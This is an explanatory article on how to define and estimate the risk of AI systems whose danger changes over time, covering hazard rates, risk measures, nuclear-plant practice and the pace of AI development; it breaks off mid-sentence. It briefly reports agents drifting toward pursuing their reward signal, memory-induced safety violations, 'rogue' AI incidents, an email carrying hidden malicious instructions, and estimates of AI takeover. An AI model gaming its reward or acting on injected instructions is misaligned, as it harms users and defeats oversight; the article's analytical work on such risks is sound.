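# Defining and Estimating Risk for AI Systems Whose Danger Changes Over Time

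## Why is one failure probability not enough for an AI system that changes?

Risk assessment for artificial intelligence (AI) estimates what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who study nuclear plants, aircraft and electronic parts, which, apart from wear, stay much the same between inspections. AI systems often change after they are tested. Developers update them, some of them store what they learn in use, and users give them more work and more permissions. The people and software around them change as well. A failure probability that was accurate for the system when it was tested can therefore be a poor estimate of its risk over the following year.

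### What risk usually means

The best-known definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They divided the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An assessor answers with a list of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage, and the risk is the whole list. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the nuclear power industry and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have made particular use of this definition.

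Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence. If one plant is certain to have an accident that kills one person, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a thousand, the formula gives one expected death for each, but hardly anybody would call the two plants equally risky. They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" and proposed instead a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Because the assessor is also unsure where the curve lies, they called for a family of curves.

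The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stays closer to the short formula in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's opening part, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The word "composite" does not specify how the two combine.

Neither definition specifies a period of time. In practice, engineers usually state the probability per unit of time, such as per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes. This works well for a power station. Kaplan and Garrick explain such a frequency as the average number of occurrences per year if the plant could run for millions upon millions of years. That explanation makes sense only if the plant stays the same throughout, so it doesn't work for an AI system that its developer replaces every few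 months.

It is safer, then, to include the time period in the definition of risk. Risk is the possible harmful outcomes of a system, how likely they are and how bad, over a stated period (the assessment period) and under stated conditions. During that period the system follows a trajectory, which is the sequence of states that the system and its surroundings pass through.

### How the danger changes

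The most obvious change is in the system itself, through software updates or, less visibly, through the build-up of memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, with a memory of past work. They replayed a stream of routine, non-hostile office tasks, took a snapshot of the memory every 200 interactions, and gave the agent the same 40 test requests at each snapshot. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the same model without memory handled the request safely. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the rate of these violations rose to roughly 30–50% for memory designs that search far back into the history. It stayed flat, often at 10–20%, for a design that favours recent items. These percentages describe the test requests, not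 everyday use, but because the requests never changed, the rise must come from what the agents had stored.

Agents that learn from their own experience can drift too, though sometimes only slightly. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent worked through more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks and reused what it had learned. Its attack success rate, the share of safety tests in which it behaved unsafely, rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. A rise of three percentage points in one experiment is weak evidence of a trend. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by contrast, reports that one form of decline could begin abruptly during 100 simulated rounds of interaction with users. In this form, the agent learns to pursue its reward signal and neglects the purpose behind it.

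Danger can also grow even if the system does not change, because the system gets more opportunities to fail. Exposure is the amount of such opportunity, measured in time, attempts, tasks or running copies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the top 0.1%) by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

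Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, and the longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January, so these changes may not all reflect lost oversight. Overall use kept growing, though. A later analysis by Anthropic, with data up to April 2026, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If the chance of harm per task is small and stays fixed while the number of tasks doubles, the chance of harm per month roughly doubles.

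An AI system's risk can also change because its surroundings change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a real mailbox at Enron, the American energy company. The messages dated from January 2000 to August 2001, when the firm was approaching collapse, email volume was surging and the topics were growing more sensitive. Violations accumulated both for the agent with memory and for a version without any, which the researchers attributed to the changing stream of email. The rising count is weak evidence on its own, because a cumulative count can never fall and part of the rise came from the larger number of messages. But nothing in the version without memory could change, so if it grew more dangerous from one month to the next, the cause was the email it received.

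Paz (2025) makes a related point about regulation in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*. A system that counts as "low-risk" under one configuration may become high-risk without any technical change, because its deployers' incentives have shifted.

Banerjee and Raju (2026) argue that an AI system's risk changes over time because of updates, new data, changed hardware and changing environments. They propose *CENTRY*, a method for estimating that risk continually while the system runs. Somewhat oddly, they still define risk at any given moment as expected harm, the average that Kaplan and Garrick warned against. NIST had made a milder claim in its 2023 framework, that some risks may be latent at one time and increase as AI systems adapt and evolve. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in support of a security model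 in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems.

### Hazard, survival and the sum of small chances

Describing danger that changes requires a quantity that can take a different value at each moment. The usual choice is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time (or per attempt) that a harmful event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate for month 20 therefore concerns only systems that have reached month 20 without the event. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which may show 45 miles an hour at one instant and a different speed the next. The handbook traces such methods to nineteenth-century insurers, and Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering, still lists "force of mortality" as another name for the hazard rate.

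If the hazard rate is the speed, the cumulative hazard is the distance: the hazard rate added up over a period, written H. The survival probability is the chance of getting through that whole period without the event. To connect the two, think of a year as a string of months. Surviving the year means surviving January, then February, and so on, so the monthly survival chances multiply. When one cuts the year into ever shorter steps, the product of all those numbers slightly below one approaches an exponential:

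survival probability = e^(−H)

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Here P is the probability that the event happens during the period, and e is a constant, approximately 2.718. When H is small, P is nearly equal to it. For example, an H of 0.01 gives a probability of just under 1%. The gap widens as H grows, because H has no upper limit but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so an H of 1 gives a probability of only 63%. IEEE's *Hazard Function* points out that anyone who knows the hazard rate at all times can recover the full distribution of failure times.

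A hypothetical system has a hazard rate of 0.1% a month in its first quarter, and the rate doubles at the start of each later quarter.

| Quarter | Hazard rate per month | Added to H | H so far | Probability of failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.021 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.024 | 0.045 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.048 | 0.093 | 8.9% |
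| 6 | 3.2% | 0.096 | 0.189 | 17.2% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 0.192 | 0.381 | 31.7% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 0.384 | 0.765 | 53.5% |

The first year has an H of 0.045 and so a failure probability of about 4.4%. The second year adds 0.72, sixteen times as much, and a system that survives the first year faces a chance of about 51% of failing in the second. (If the hazard rate climbed smoothly instead of in quarterly steps, the two figures would be about 6.3% and 65%.)

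Suppose an assessor correctly calculates the risk for the first year and reports it as "4.4% a year". A customer who applies that figure to two years gets 8.6%, but the right answer is 53.5%. The error comes from the words "a year", which present the average over one stretch of a rising curve as a constant rate. An assessor who measured only the first month would do even worse, since 0.1% a month comes to 1.2% a year. By the last quarter, the system accumulates more risk in eleven days than in its entire first year.

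The same mistake can also overstate risk. If the hazard rate began at the same 0.1% a month and halved every quarter, the probability of failure would be about 0.56% in the first year and 0.035% in the second. In the first three months, this system and the one whose rate doubles every quarter each have a failure probability of 0.3%, so even a precise estimate for that quarter couldn't tell them apart. That requires knowing which way the rate is heading, and why. The doubling is only an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. If it continued through a third year, only about one in 216,000 of the original systems would still be running, which is a reason to be wary of extending any such curve very far. A trajectory can also be summarized by its peak hazard rate instead of the probability of failure over the whole period.

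Engineers can often use one number because many products have a nearly constant hazard rate for most of their lives. The NIST handbook describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high and falls quickly, stays flat for a long period, and rises again as the product wears out. During the flat period, the mean time between failures is a good description. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, consider such calculations insufficient for modern AI because its decision procedures are opaque and often change. Further training, a new release or, in advanced cases, the AI itself can change them. The system may also discover and exploit previously unknown ways of failing.

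In principle, a hazard rate that varies over time can account for the rewriting. Undiscovered ways of failing are a harder problem because they add entries to Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios that nobody has estimated. Kaplan and Garrick foresaw that the list could be incomplete and proposed a catch-all entry for scenarios the assessor has not thought of. Its probability is estimated partly from the fact that none of those scenarios has happened so far. For an AI system, much of that reassuring experience may come from earlier versions.

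### What a hazard rate leaves out

Even a perfectly known hazard rate covers only part of risk, because the events it counts may differ enormously in severity. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents of its AI going "rogue", which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two new incidents "critical", yet did not discover or disclose them until months later. A rate based only on the number of incidents would give a critical incident the same weight as a trivial one. An assessor can instead estimate a separate hazard rate for each level of severity, but each estimate then rests on fewer events. Late discovery also makes the count for recent months too low.

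A single failure probability also leaves out recovery. In the NIST handbook, hazard rates strictly apply only to the first failure of things that nobody repairs. For a system that is repaired and returned to use, the handbook uses the rate of occurrence of failures, which is the average number of failures per unit of time. According to the handbook, a repair may leave the system as good as new, better or worse. Most AI failures so far have been repairable, since a developer can patch the agent and restart it. The strict hazard rate fits best when a second failure is impossible, as with an irreversible catastrophe.

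A hazard rate also doesn't measure whether the damage can be undone. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer. Two agents with the same hazard rate could differ greatly in that share. Some harm isn't captured by a hazard rate because it builds up from many small, unremarkable effects and has no moment of failure to count.

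## Which feature of a trajectory should count as its risk?

An assessor who knew an AI system's hazard rate for every day of the coming year would still have to decide which figure to report. The options include the rate's total over the year, its peak, its average and the time it spends above some limit, and these may rank the same systems differently. *Handling Time-Cumulated Risk Measures Through Frequencies and Probabilities*, a textbook section on modelling, says that a thorough definition of a risk measure includes its time basis, and lists average and maximal levels over a period among the alternatives.

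Haimes (2009), in *On the Complex Definition of Risk*, argued that the consequences of an event depend partly on when it happens, because the states of a system change over time. Suppose an AI agent receives an email containing hidden malicious instructions. The email may do little harm if the agent cannot spend money, but it could be expensive if the agent had gained permission to make payments a week earlier. Risk is therefore a function of the initiating event, the states of the system and its environment, and the time frame. Haimes still described risk as a measure of the probability and severity of consequences, which does not specify how to reduce a changing state to a single figure.

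### Seven candidate measures

In the table below, h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, H(t) is the cumulative hazard up to t, S(t) is the probability of surviving until t, and D is the total damage.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by a date | 1 − S(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t)) | The chance that the event happens before the date |
| Peak hazard | maximum of h(t) | How dangerous the worst moment is |
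| Expected harm | average of D, where D is the damage per month added up over time | The damage one would see on average across many such systems |
| Average harm in the worst cases | average of D over the worst 5% of outcomes | How bad things are when they go badly |
| Time above a limit | total time during which h(t) exceeds the limit | How long the system is too dangerous |
| Expected time to failure | S(t) added up over all future time | How long such systems last on average |
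| Speed of recovery | λ in r(t) = r₀e^(−λt) | How quickly risk falls back after a disturbance |

Financial analysts call the average over the worst cases "expected shortfall". It distinguishes between Kaplan and Garrick's two plants, which have the same expected harm. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the plant with the certain, small accident averages one death, while the plant with the rare, large accident averages 20.

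The formula for recovery comes from *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (Vogel and Langendörfer, 2026). CPSoS stands for cyber-physical systems of systems, which are networks of machines controlled by software. In the model, a disturbance raises risk to a peak, r₀, after which it decays at the rate λ. The area under the curve, called the cumulative impact, is then r₀/λ. A peak of 4 that decays at a rate of 2 per month has the same cumulative impact as a peak of 1 that decays at a rate of 0.5 per month.

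Vogel and Langendörfer illustrated this with a simulated device that runs on a battery and solar power. A passive version kept its energy use constant as the battery drained, and it had the highest peak and the longest exposure. A second version switched off non-critical parts once the battery was already low, which helped somewhat. A third version cut its energy use early and had the lowest cumulative impact. They acknowledge that the simulation only illustrates the formulas.

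The formula also does not fully fit the simulation, where risk settles at a normal level that need not be zero. If that level is above zero, the area under the curve grows without limit, so an assessor would have to count only the risk above it. If r(t) is a hazard rate, this excess area is the cumulative hazard that the disturbance added, which the assessor can convert into a probability in the usual way.

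### Three systems with the same yearly risk

Three hypothetical AI agents, Steady, Early and Late, each have a 10% probability of a serious failure during the year. Steady has the same hazard rate throughout. Early is dangerous in January, perhaps because setup mistakes cause trouble almost immediately, and is fairly safe afterwards. Late is fairly safe until December, when its operator plans to give it access to payments. Each agent can fail only once, and a failure costs $1 million.

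| | Steady | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per month | 0.88% | 10% in January, then 0.05% | 0.05%, then 10% in December |
| Probability of failure in the year | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Peak hazard per month | 0.88% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Time above 1% per month | none | 1 month | 1 month |
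| Expected time to failure, if December's rate continues | 9.5 years | 151 years | 21 months |
| Recovery | no peak | after January | none within the year |
| Probability of failure in July–December, if none before | 5.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

The yearly probability, the expected harm and the average over the worst cases are the same for all three trajectories. Peak hazard and time above the limit distinguish Steady from the other two, but not Early from Late. Time above the limit also depends heavily on the choice of limit. With a limit of 0.5% per month, Steady would be above it for the whole year and the others for only one month.

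Expected time to failure does separate all three, but misleadingly. Nearly one in ten Early agents fails in January, but the survivors last so long that the average life is 151 years, which makes Early look by far the safest. The calculation also assumes that December's hazard rate continues forever, which is hard to defend for an AI system that its developer will soon replace.

The timing matters to anyone who can still intervene. If the operator of Late shuts it down at the end of November, its probability of failure drops from 10% to about 0.5%. The same shutdown would reduce Steady's probability only to 9.2%, and Early's by almost nothing. Early's operator has to act before or during January, for example by restricting the agent's permissions for the first few weeks.

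The bottom row of the table is the most useful for this purpose, though it is rarely the headline figure. After six months without a failure, the three agents have identical records, but Early has almost no risk left for the year and Late has nearly all of its risk ahead. Reporting the remaining probability of failure at each date when somebody could act helps the operator plan. The yearly total is still worth reporting for comparison with other systems, but it is not enough on its own to decide when to act.

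### How long to count the damage

Stating the assessment period leaves open how long to count the consequences of each harmful event. *The role of time in risk and risk analysis* (Logan, Aven and colleagues, 2021) separates the period of watching an activity for harmful events (τ) from the period after each event in which its consequences are counted (η). The paper credits Haimes with adding "Over what time frame?" to the standard questions of risk analysis, but argues that this question covers only τ.

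Their main example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. They cite 534 excess deaths in the first month and 1,654 by the sixth. The toll kept rising after the storm had passed because infrastructure and water supplies had failed. An analyst who stopped counting after a month would put the expected deaths from such hurricanes at about a third of the six-month figure. Estimates of Maria's death toll differ widely, though, and the example omits that uncertainty.

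The choice of η can also change how the three AI agents compare. Suppose a failure now does $1 million of damage every month for twelve months, as might happen if criminals obtained customer data and kept using it. If the assessor counts all twelve months, the expected harm is about $1.2 million for each agent. If the assessor stops counting on 31 December, it is $1.12 million for Early, $0.61 million for Steady and $0.08 million for Late. Late then looks about thirteen times safer than Early, but only because the assessor stops counting before most of Late's damage has occurred.

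This error is easy to make because annual reports end on a fixed date. Logan and colleagues warn that the time horizon may change how an analyst ranks safety measures, because one that looks best in the short term may do harm in the long term. A very long assessment period doesn't prevent the error either. They cite a 1992 study that covered 10,000 years of possible volcanic eruptions at the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but considered only whether an eruption would disrupt the site, not what would follow.

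How to measure damage over time is a separate choice. For a town that loses access to food shops after a hurricane, Logan and colleagues add up the daily loss of access until recovery. For a nuclear plant, they suggest the maximum loss of function, because the plant may fail catastrophically if its function drops below some level. Either measure could suit an AI system. A customer-service agent that gives bad answers does damage in proportion to how long it runs, whereas an agent that controls a power grid may cause catastrophic harm by going badly wrong for only a moment.

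### Average and present risk in nuclear plants

Nuclear operators have used several of these measures side by side for decades. Their basic measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. A conventional analysis estimates its average over time. But a plant's risk rises when a backup pump is out of service, for example, so many operators also run a risk monitor, a program that recalculates the frequency for the plant's current configuration. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers* (2005), the first risk monitors went into operation in 1988, and more than 110 were running by the end of 2003.

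In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can allow a plant to extend the deadline for repairing safety equipment if the calculated risk is low enough. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, a template for granting that permission, combines limits on different features of the trajectory:

- The plant's total core damage frequency must be below 1 in 10,000 per year.
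- Operators may not voluntarily enter a configuration with a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per year.
- The additional probability of core damage that builds up during a repair may not exceed 1 in 100,000, and operators must take steps to manage the risk if they expect it to exceed a tenth of that.
- The extended deadline may never be longer than 30 days.

Suppose a repair raises the core damage frequency by the full 1 in 1,000 per year. The plant uses up its allowance for that repair in less than four days. During that time, core damage is at least ten times as likely as the yearly limit allows on average. But the repair adds only 1 in 100,000 to the year's total, a tenth of the yearly limit, so someone who looked only at the yearly figure would hardly notice the dangerous period.

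Chinese practice is similar. *Use of Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Configuration Risk Management* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with separate coloured zones for instantaneous and cumulative risk. The yellow zone for instantaneous risk begins at twice the plant's own baseline, so a large increase can put a plant in it even if its absolute risk is still low. The red zone begins at 1 in 1,000 per year, and a running reactor that reaches it must shut down immediately. When equipment fails, staff must assess the new configuration within an hour.

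AI developers could copy the structure fairly directly, with one limit on risk over the year, another on risk in the present configuration, and a new calculation whenever a model, permission or tool changes. Calculating the risk would be harder. A plant's risk monitor relies on a detailed model of how the plant's parts can fail, and the NRC requires that model to reflect the plant as built, operated and maintained. Nobody has a comparable model for calculating an AI agent's hazard rate after it gains, for example, the ability to send email.

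### Approving today, rejecting tomorrow

Someone who recalculates risk as time passes may find that the rule they use contradicts itself. An approval rule is time-consistent if nobody who follows it will approve a plan today that they are bound to reject tomorrow, or the reverse. (The usual mathematical condition is stronger: if one plan will look at least as risky as another tomorrow in every possible situation, it must look at least as risky today.)

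Suppose a company wants to run an AI agent for two years. The probability of a serious failure is 1% in the first year. If the agent gets through that year without one, the probability is 8% in the second, when the company will give it more permissions. The company approves any plan whose average risk over the remaining years is at most 5% a year. At the start, the average is 4.5%, so the company approves the plan. A year later, nothing has gone wrong, which was 99% likely, and nobody has learned anything new about the agent. But the average for the remaining year is 8%, so the company has to reject the plan it approved. By then it may have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

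The low first year makes the plan's average acceptable, but it drops out of the average once it is over. This cannot happen if the managers limit the total probability of failure by a fixed date, which is 8.9% at the start and 8% after the first year. New information could still raise that probability, but for a system that has survived, the remaining probability is on average no higher than the original one. The date has to stay fixed, because if the operator of Late only ever looked six months ahead, the risk would foreseeably rise from 0.3% in January to 9.7% in July.

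Averaging over the worst cases can cause the opposite reversal. Suppose a company rejects any plan whose average harm in the worst 10% of outcomes exceeds $12 million. A test tomorrow will show, with equal probability, either that the plan is certain to do $10 million of damage or that it has a 1% chance of doing $100 million and will otherwise do none. In both cases the average over the worst 10% is $10 million, so the company will approve the plan whatever the test shows. Today, however, the $100 million disaster has a 0.5% chance and falls entirely within the worst 10% of outcomes. The other 9.5% are $10 million losses, so the average is $14.5 million. The company therefore rejects the plan today, although it knows it would approve it tomorrow.

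Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary work by two Federal Reserve researchers, use a measure that avoids such reversals, the entropic risk measure. Its standard form is

(1/θ) × ln(average of e^(θD))

where ln is the natural logarithm and θ expresses how strongly the assessor wants to avoid large losses. In the example, with damage in millions of dollars and θ = 0.02, tomorrow's figure will be either 10 or 3.1, and today's is 6.7. Today's figure always lies between the lowest and highest of tomorrow's possible figures, so the company can never be bound to change its mind.

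Choosing θ is difficult. At θ = 0.02, a certain loss of $10 million ranks as worse than a 1% chance of losing $100 million. At θ = 0.05, the order reverses, with the 1% chance scoring 18.1 against 10. Time consistency gives no reason to prefer either value, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative. For most users, a total probability with a fixed deadline is probably easier to defend, if they report the severity of the harm separately.

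### The risk depends on what people do about it

The yearly figures given so far for Steady, Early and Late are for agents that run until they fail or the year ends. Real operators react to what they see, for example by withdrawing permissions, installing a patch or switching a system off, and each reaction changes the trajectory whose risk the assessor is estimating. A risk figure is therefore incomplete without a policy, which is a description of who will respond to what, and how.

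Suppose the operators of all three agents plan a review at the end of November, and each operator has an 80% chance of shutting its agent down. "If nothing changes", the probability of failure is 10% for each agent. "With the expected response", it is 2.4% for Late, 9.4% for Steady and still 10% for Early. The response is the same in all three cases, but it comes before most of the danger only for Late.

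The figure "if nothing changes" is attractive because it doesn't depend on guesses about human behaviour, and because people can use it to see how much harm their response has to prevent. But it is based on a future that nobody expects, and it may be too low, because people's responses can also increase the risk. Users sometimes supervise an agent less when it has a good record, as Anthropic's figures on automatic approval suggest, and attackers adapt to defences. Haimes (2011), in *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, argued that a terrorist threat and the state of its target depend on each other. Nagaraj and Lee find something similar in a model of cyberattacks on AI agents: if an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, better detection diverts that effort towards irreversible harm.

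The figure "with the expected response" is the better forecast if the assessor is right about the response, so an insurer, for example, would want it. Its weakness is that it includes the effect of actions that may never happen, and publishing it may make them less likely. A manager who reads that Late's risk is 2.4% may skip the November review as unnecessary, and without that review the risk is 10%.

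In some cases no single figure can be correct. Suppose Late's operator will shut it down at the end of November if the reported risk is 5% or more, and will otherwise leave it running. Any report of 5% or more then leads to a shutdown and a true risk of about 0.5%, while any lower report leaves Late running with a true risk of 10%, so every report is wrong. If the chance of a shutdown instead rose smoothly with the reported risk and reached certainty at 10%, a report of about 5.1% would be correct, but the assessor would have to know exactly how the operator would react to find that figure. The assessor can avoid the problem by reporting both figures with their conditions, because "10% if it keeps running, 0.5% if you shut it down at the end of November" is true whatever the operator decides.

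Nuclear practice offers one way to make the second figure credible. The NRC lets operators count some compensating actions when they calculate a plant's risk, but the actions must be in the station's procedures or work instructions, and the model must include the possibility that people will fail to carry them out. An AI developer that counts an emergency shutdown in its risk estimate could meet the same standard by writing down who may order the shutdown and what would trigger it, and by using drills to estimate how often it works.

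Nagaraj and Lee raise a more basic challenge. In their model, no way of monitoring the agents and intervening while they run changes the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. Only measures taken in advance, such as removing a dangerous ability or reducing dependence on one shared AI model, change it. If they are right, the two figures would be equal for such catastrophes whenever the expected response consists of monitoring.

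The result depends on an assumption about how irreversible actions happen, and a related result in the same work assumes outright that review cannot intercept them. That assumption seems realistic for an agent that can wipe a database in a second. It is less convincing for an agent that needs a person's approval before each deletion, or for Late, whose operator can anticipate December. For such systems the response still matters, and the assessor should say which actions can be stopped in time.

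"If nothing changes" needs a definition for an AI agent that receives a new model every few months. It could mean that the developer freezes the agent in its present form, or that the planned updates go ahead without further safety measures. For Late, freezing the agent's permissions would remove almost all of the risk, because the danger comes from a planned change. Both figures should therefore include the planned updates, so that they differ only in the response.

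## Does danger build up with time or with each advance in capability?

If a developer freezes an AI system in its present form, its capability stops growing, but the system keeps running, and every further month brings another chance of failure. Whether a freeze reduces the total danger depends on how much of the danger comes from having the system and how much comes from improving it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the first kind state risk, which builds up for as long as a system of a given capability exists or runs, and the second kind step risk, which comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes.

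In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the probability that a large one has struck Earth grows with every year. His main example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. The danger rises sharply around the time of that event and then stops growing, because either a catastrophe has happened or the AI is on humanity's side and can prevent other catastrophes.

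With this distinction, we can estimate when it would be best to build such an AI. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1 percentage point, because researchers would have more time to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Each year of delay would also prolong our exposure to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers, but that adds only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk. Delay would therefore be worthwhile unless the dangers that a friendly superintelligence could remove, including man-made ones such as engineered pandemics, added up to more than about 1% a year. This threshold depends on a rough guess, which assumes that the risk from AI starts at 50% and that about 50 years of research would bring it close to zero.

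A usable model of AI risk needs to include both the risk that comes with each advance in capability (step risk) and the risk that builds up over time. An AI that causes no harm at launch can still fail later, when its memory, permissions or surroundings have changed. Modeling only step risk, though convenient, is therefore hard to defend for systems that people run for years.

### Adding state and step hazard together

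Let F stand for the system's capability, v for the speed of progress (capability gained per month) and λ for the hazard rate:

λ = h(F) + k(F) × v

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. When development stops, v is zero and only h(F) remains.

To find the cumulative hazard, divide the whole advance into small gains of size ΔF. Each gain takes ΔF/v months. Its state hazard is h × ΔF/v, which grows as the speed falls. Its step hazard is k × v × ΔF/v, in which the speed cancels out and leaves k × ΔF. Adding up all the small gains gives

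H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Halving the speed doubles the first term and does not affect the second. If the developer completes the whole advance anyway, going more slowly throughout can only add danger, unless people learn or do something useful in the extra time. (Stopping for good is different, because it avoids all the later steps.)

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives example numbers for an AI "takeoff" in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover. The group describes itself as highly uncertain and gives these numbers, which are judgements rather than measurements, "for the sake of example".

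A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Suppose half of this is state hazard and half is step hazard, and the developer then takes twice as long over every part of the advance.

| | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 75% |
| Half speed, 36 months, nothing learned in the extra time | 1.386 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 87.5% |
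| Half speed, with every hazard a third lower | 0.924 | 0.462 | 1.386 | 75% |

In the second row, the developer knows as much about safety at each level of capability as it would have at full speed. The third row shows how much the developer would have to learn to offset the risk added by the delay. If what it learns in the extra 18 months lets it cut every hazard by a third, the slow path is as safe as the fast one, and a larger cut makes it safer.

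Extra time could help in two ways. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish between learning how harmful a technology is and reducing the harm, for example through safety research or new laws. Learning that a system is dangerous may lead people to stop before the next step, even though it doesn't make that system safer. They also allow for the possibility that harm becomes harder to reduce once a technology is widely used, which would be a reason to slow down early.

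### The argument for going faster

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Its simplest model contains only state risk, meaning that the hazard rate depends on the current level of technology. Technology always rises in this model, so civilisation passes through every level exactly once. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level and so lowers the cumulative hazard.

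Suppose one technology carries a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, and its successor carries 3% a year for another ten before a safe technology replaces it. The cumulative hazard is 0.4, and the probability of catastrophe is 33%. If development is twice as fast, each stage lasts five years and the probability falls to 18%. But the probability of catastrophe in the first ten years rises from 9.5% to 18%, because the more dangerous stage arrives sooner. Acceleration therefore increases the risk over a ten-year assessment period but reduces it over the whole future.

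The gains in survival can be small. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrations, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ahead ten years in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the danger eventually falls, and falls quickly enough. They suggest it might because, as people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The hazard rate could then rise at first and fall later, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, similar to one economists have proposed for pollution. This assumes that governments respond sensibly to the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

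The simple model also assumes that everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)². The safety factor shrinks over time at the same rate however fast technology advances. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Many people have a similar worry about AI, that legislatures, courts and safety researchers may not be able to keep up if companies develop models faster.

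Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, makes the result less clear. They make its hazard rate proportional to v^ζ, where v is speed and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how sharply the hazard rate rises with speed. An advance of a given size takes time proportional to 1/v, so its total step hazard is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

- If ζ is 1, the hazard is proportional to speed, and speed makes no difference to the total. The formula for h and k above is of this kind.
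- If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the total.
- If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises it. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total step hazard.

An exponent above 1 seems plausible for AI. Developers who advance faster have less time to notice that one change has gone wrong before they make the next, and several untested changes may interact.

With both state hazard and an exponent of 2, there is a safest speed. The hazard per unit of capability is h/v + c × v, where h is the state hazard, v is the speed and c is a constant. It is lowest when the two terms are equal. If h is 0.01 and c is 0.04, the safest speed is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.04. Going twice as fast or half as fast raises it to 0.05. The safest speed approaches zero as h does.

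The latest version of the paper reaches the same conclusion more generally. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, says that the safest growth rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that it "may easily be high". The quoted result compares some progress with none, so it does not establish 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually increases the danger. Whether the safest speed is above or below the present one depends on h and c, and nobody knows the value of either for AI.

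Sensible policy could make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because greater danger at any moment justifies stricter precautions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once such precautions have begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as

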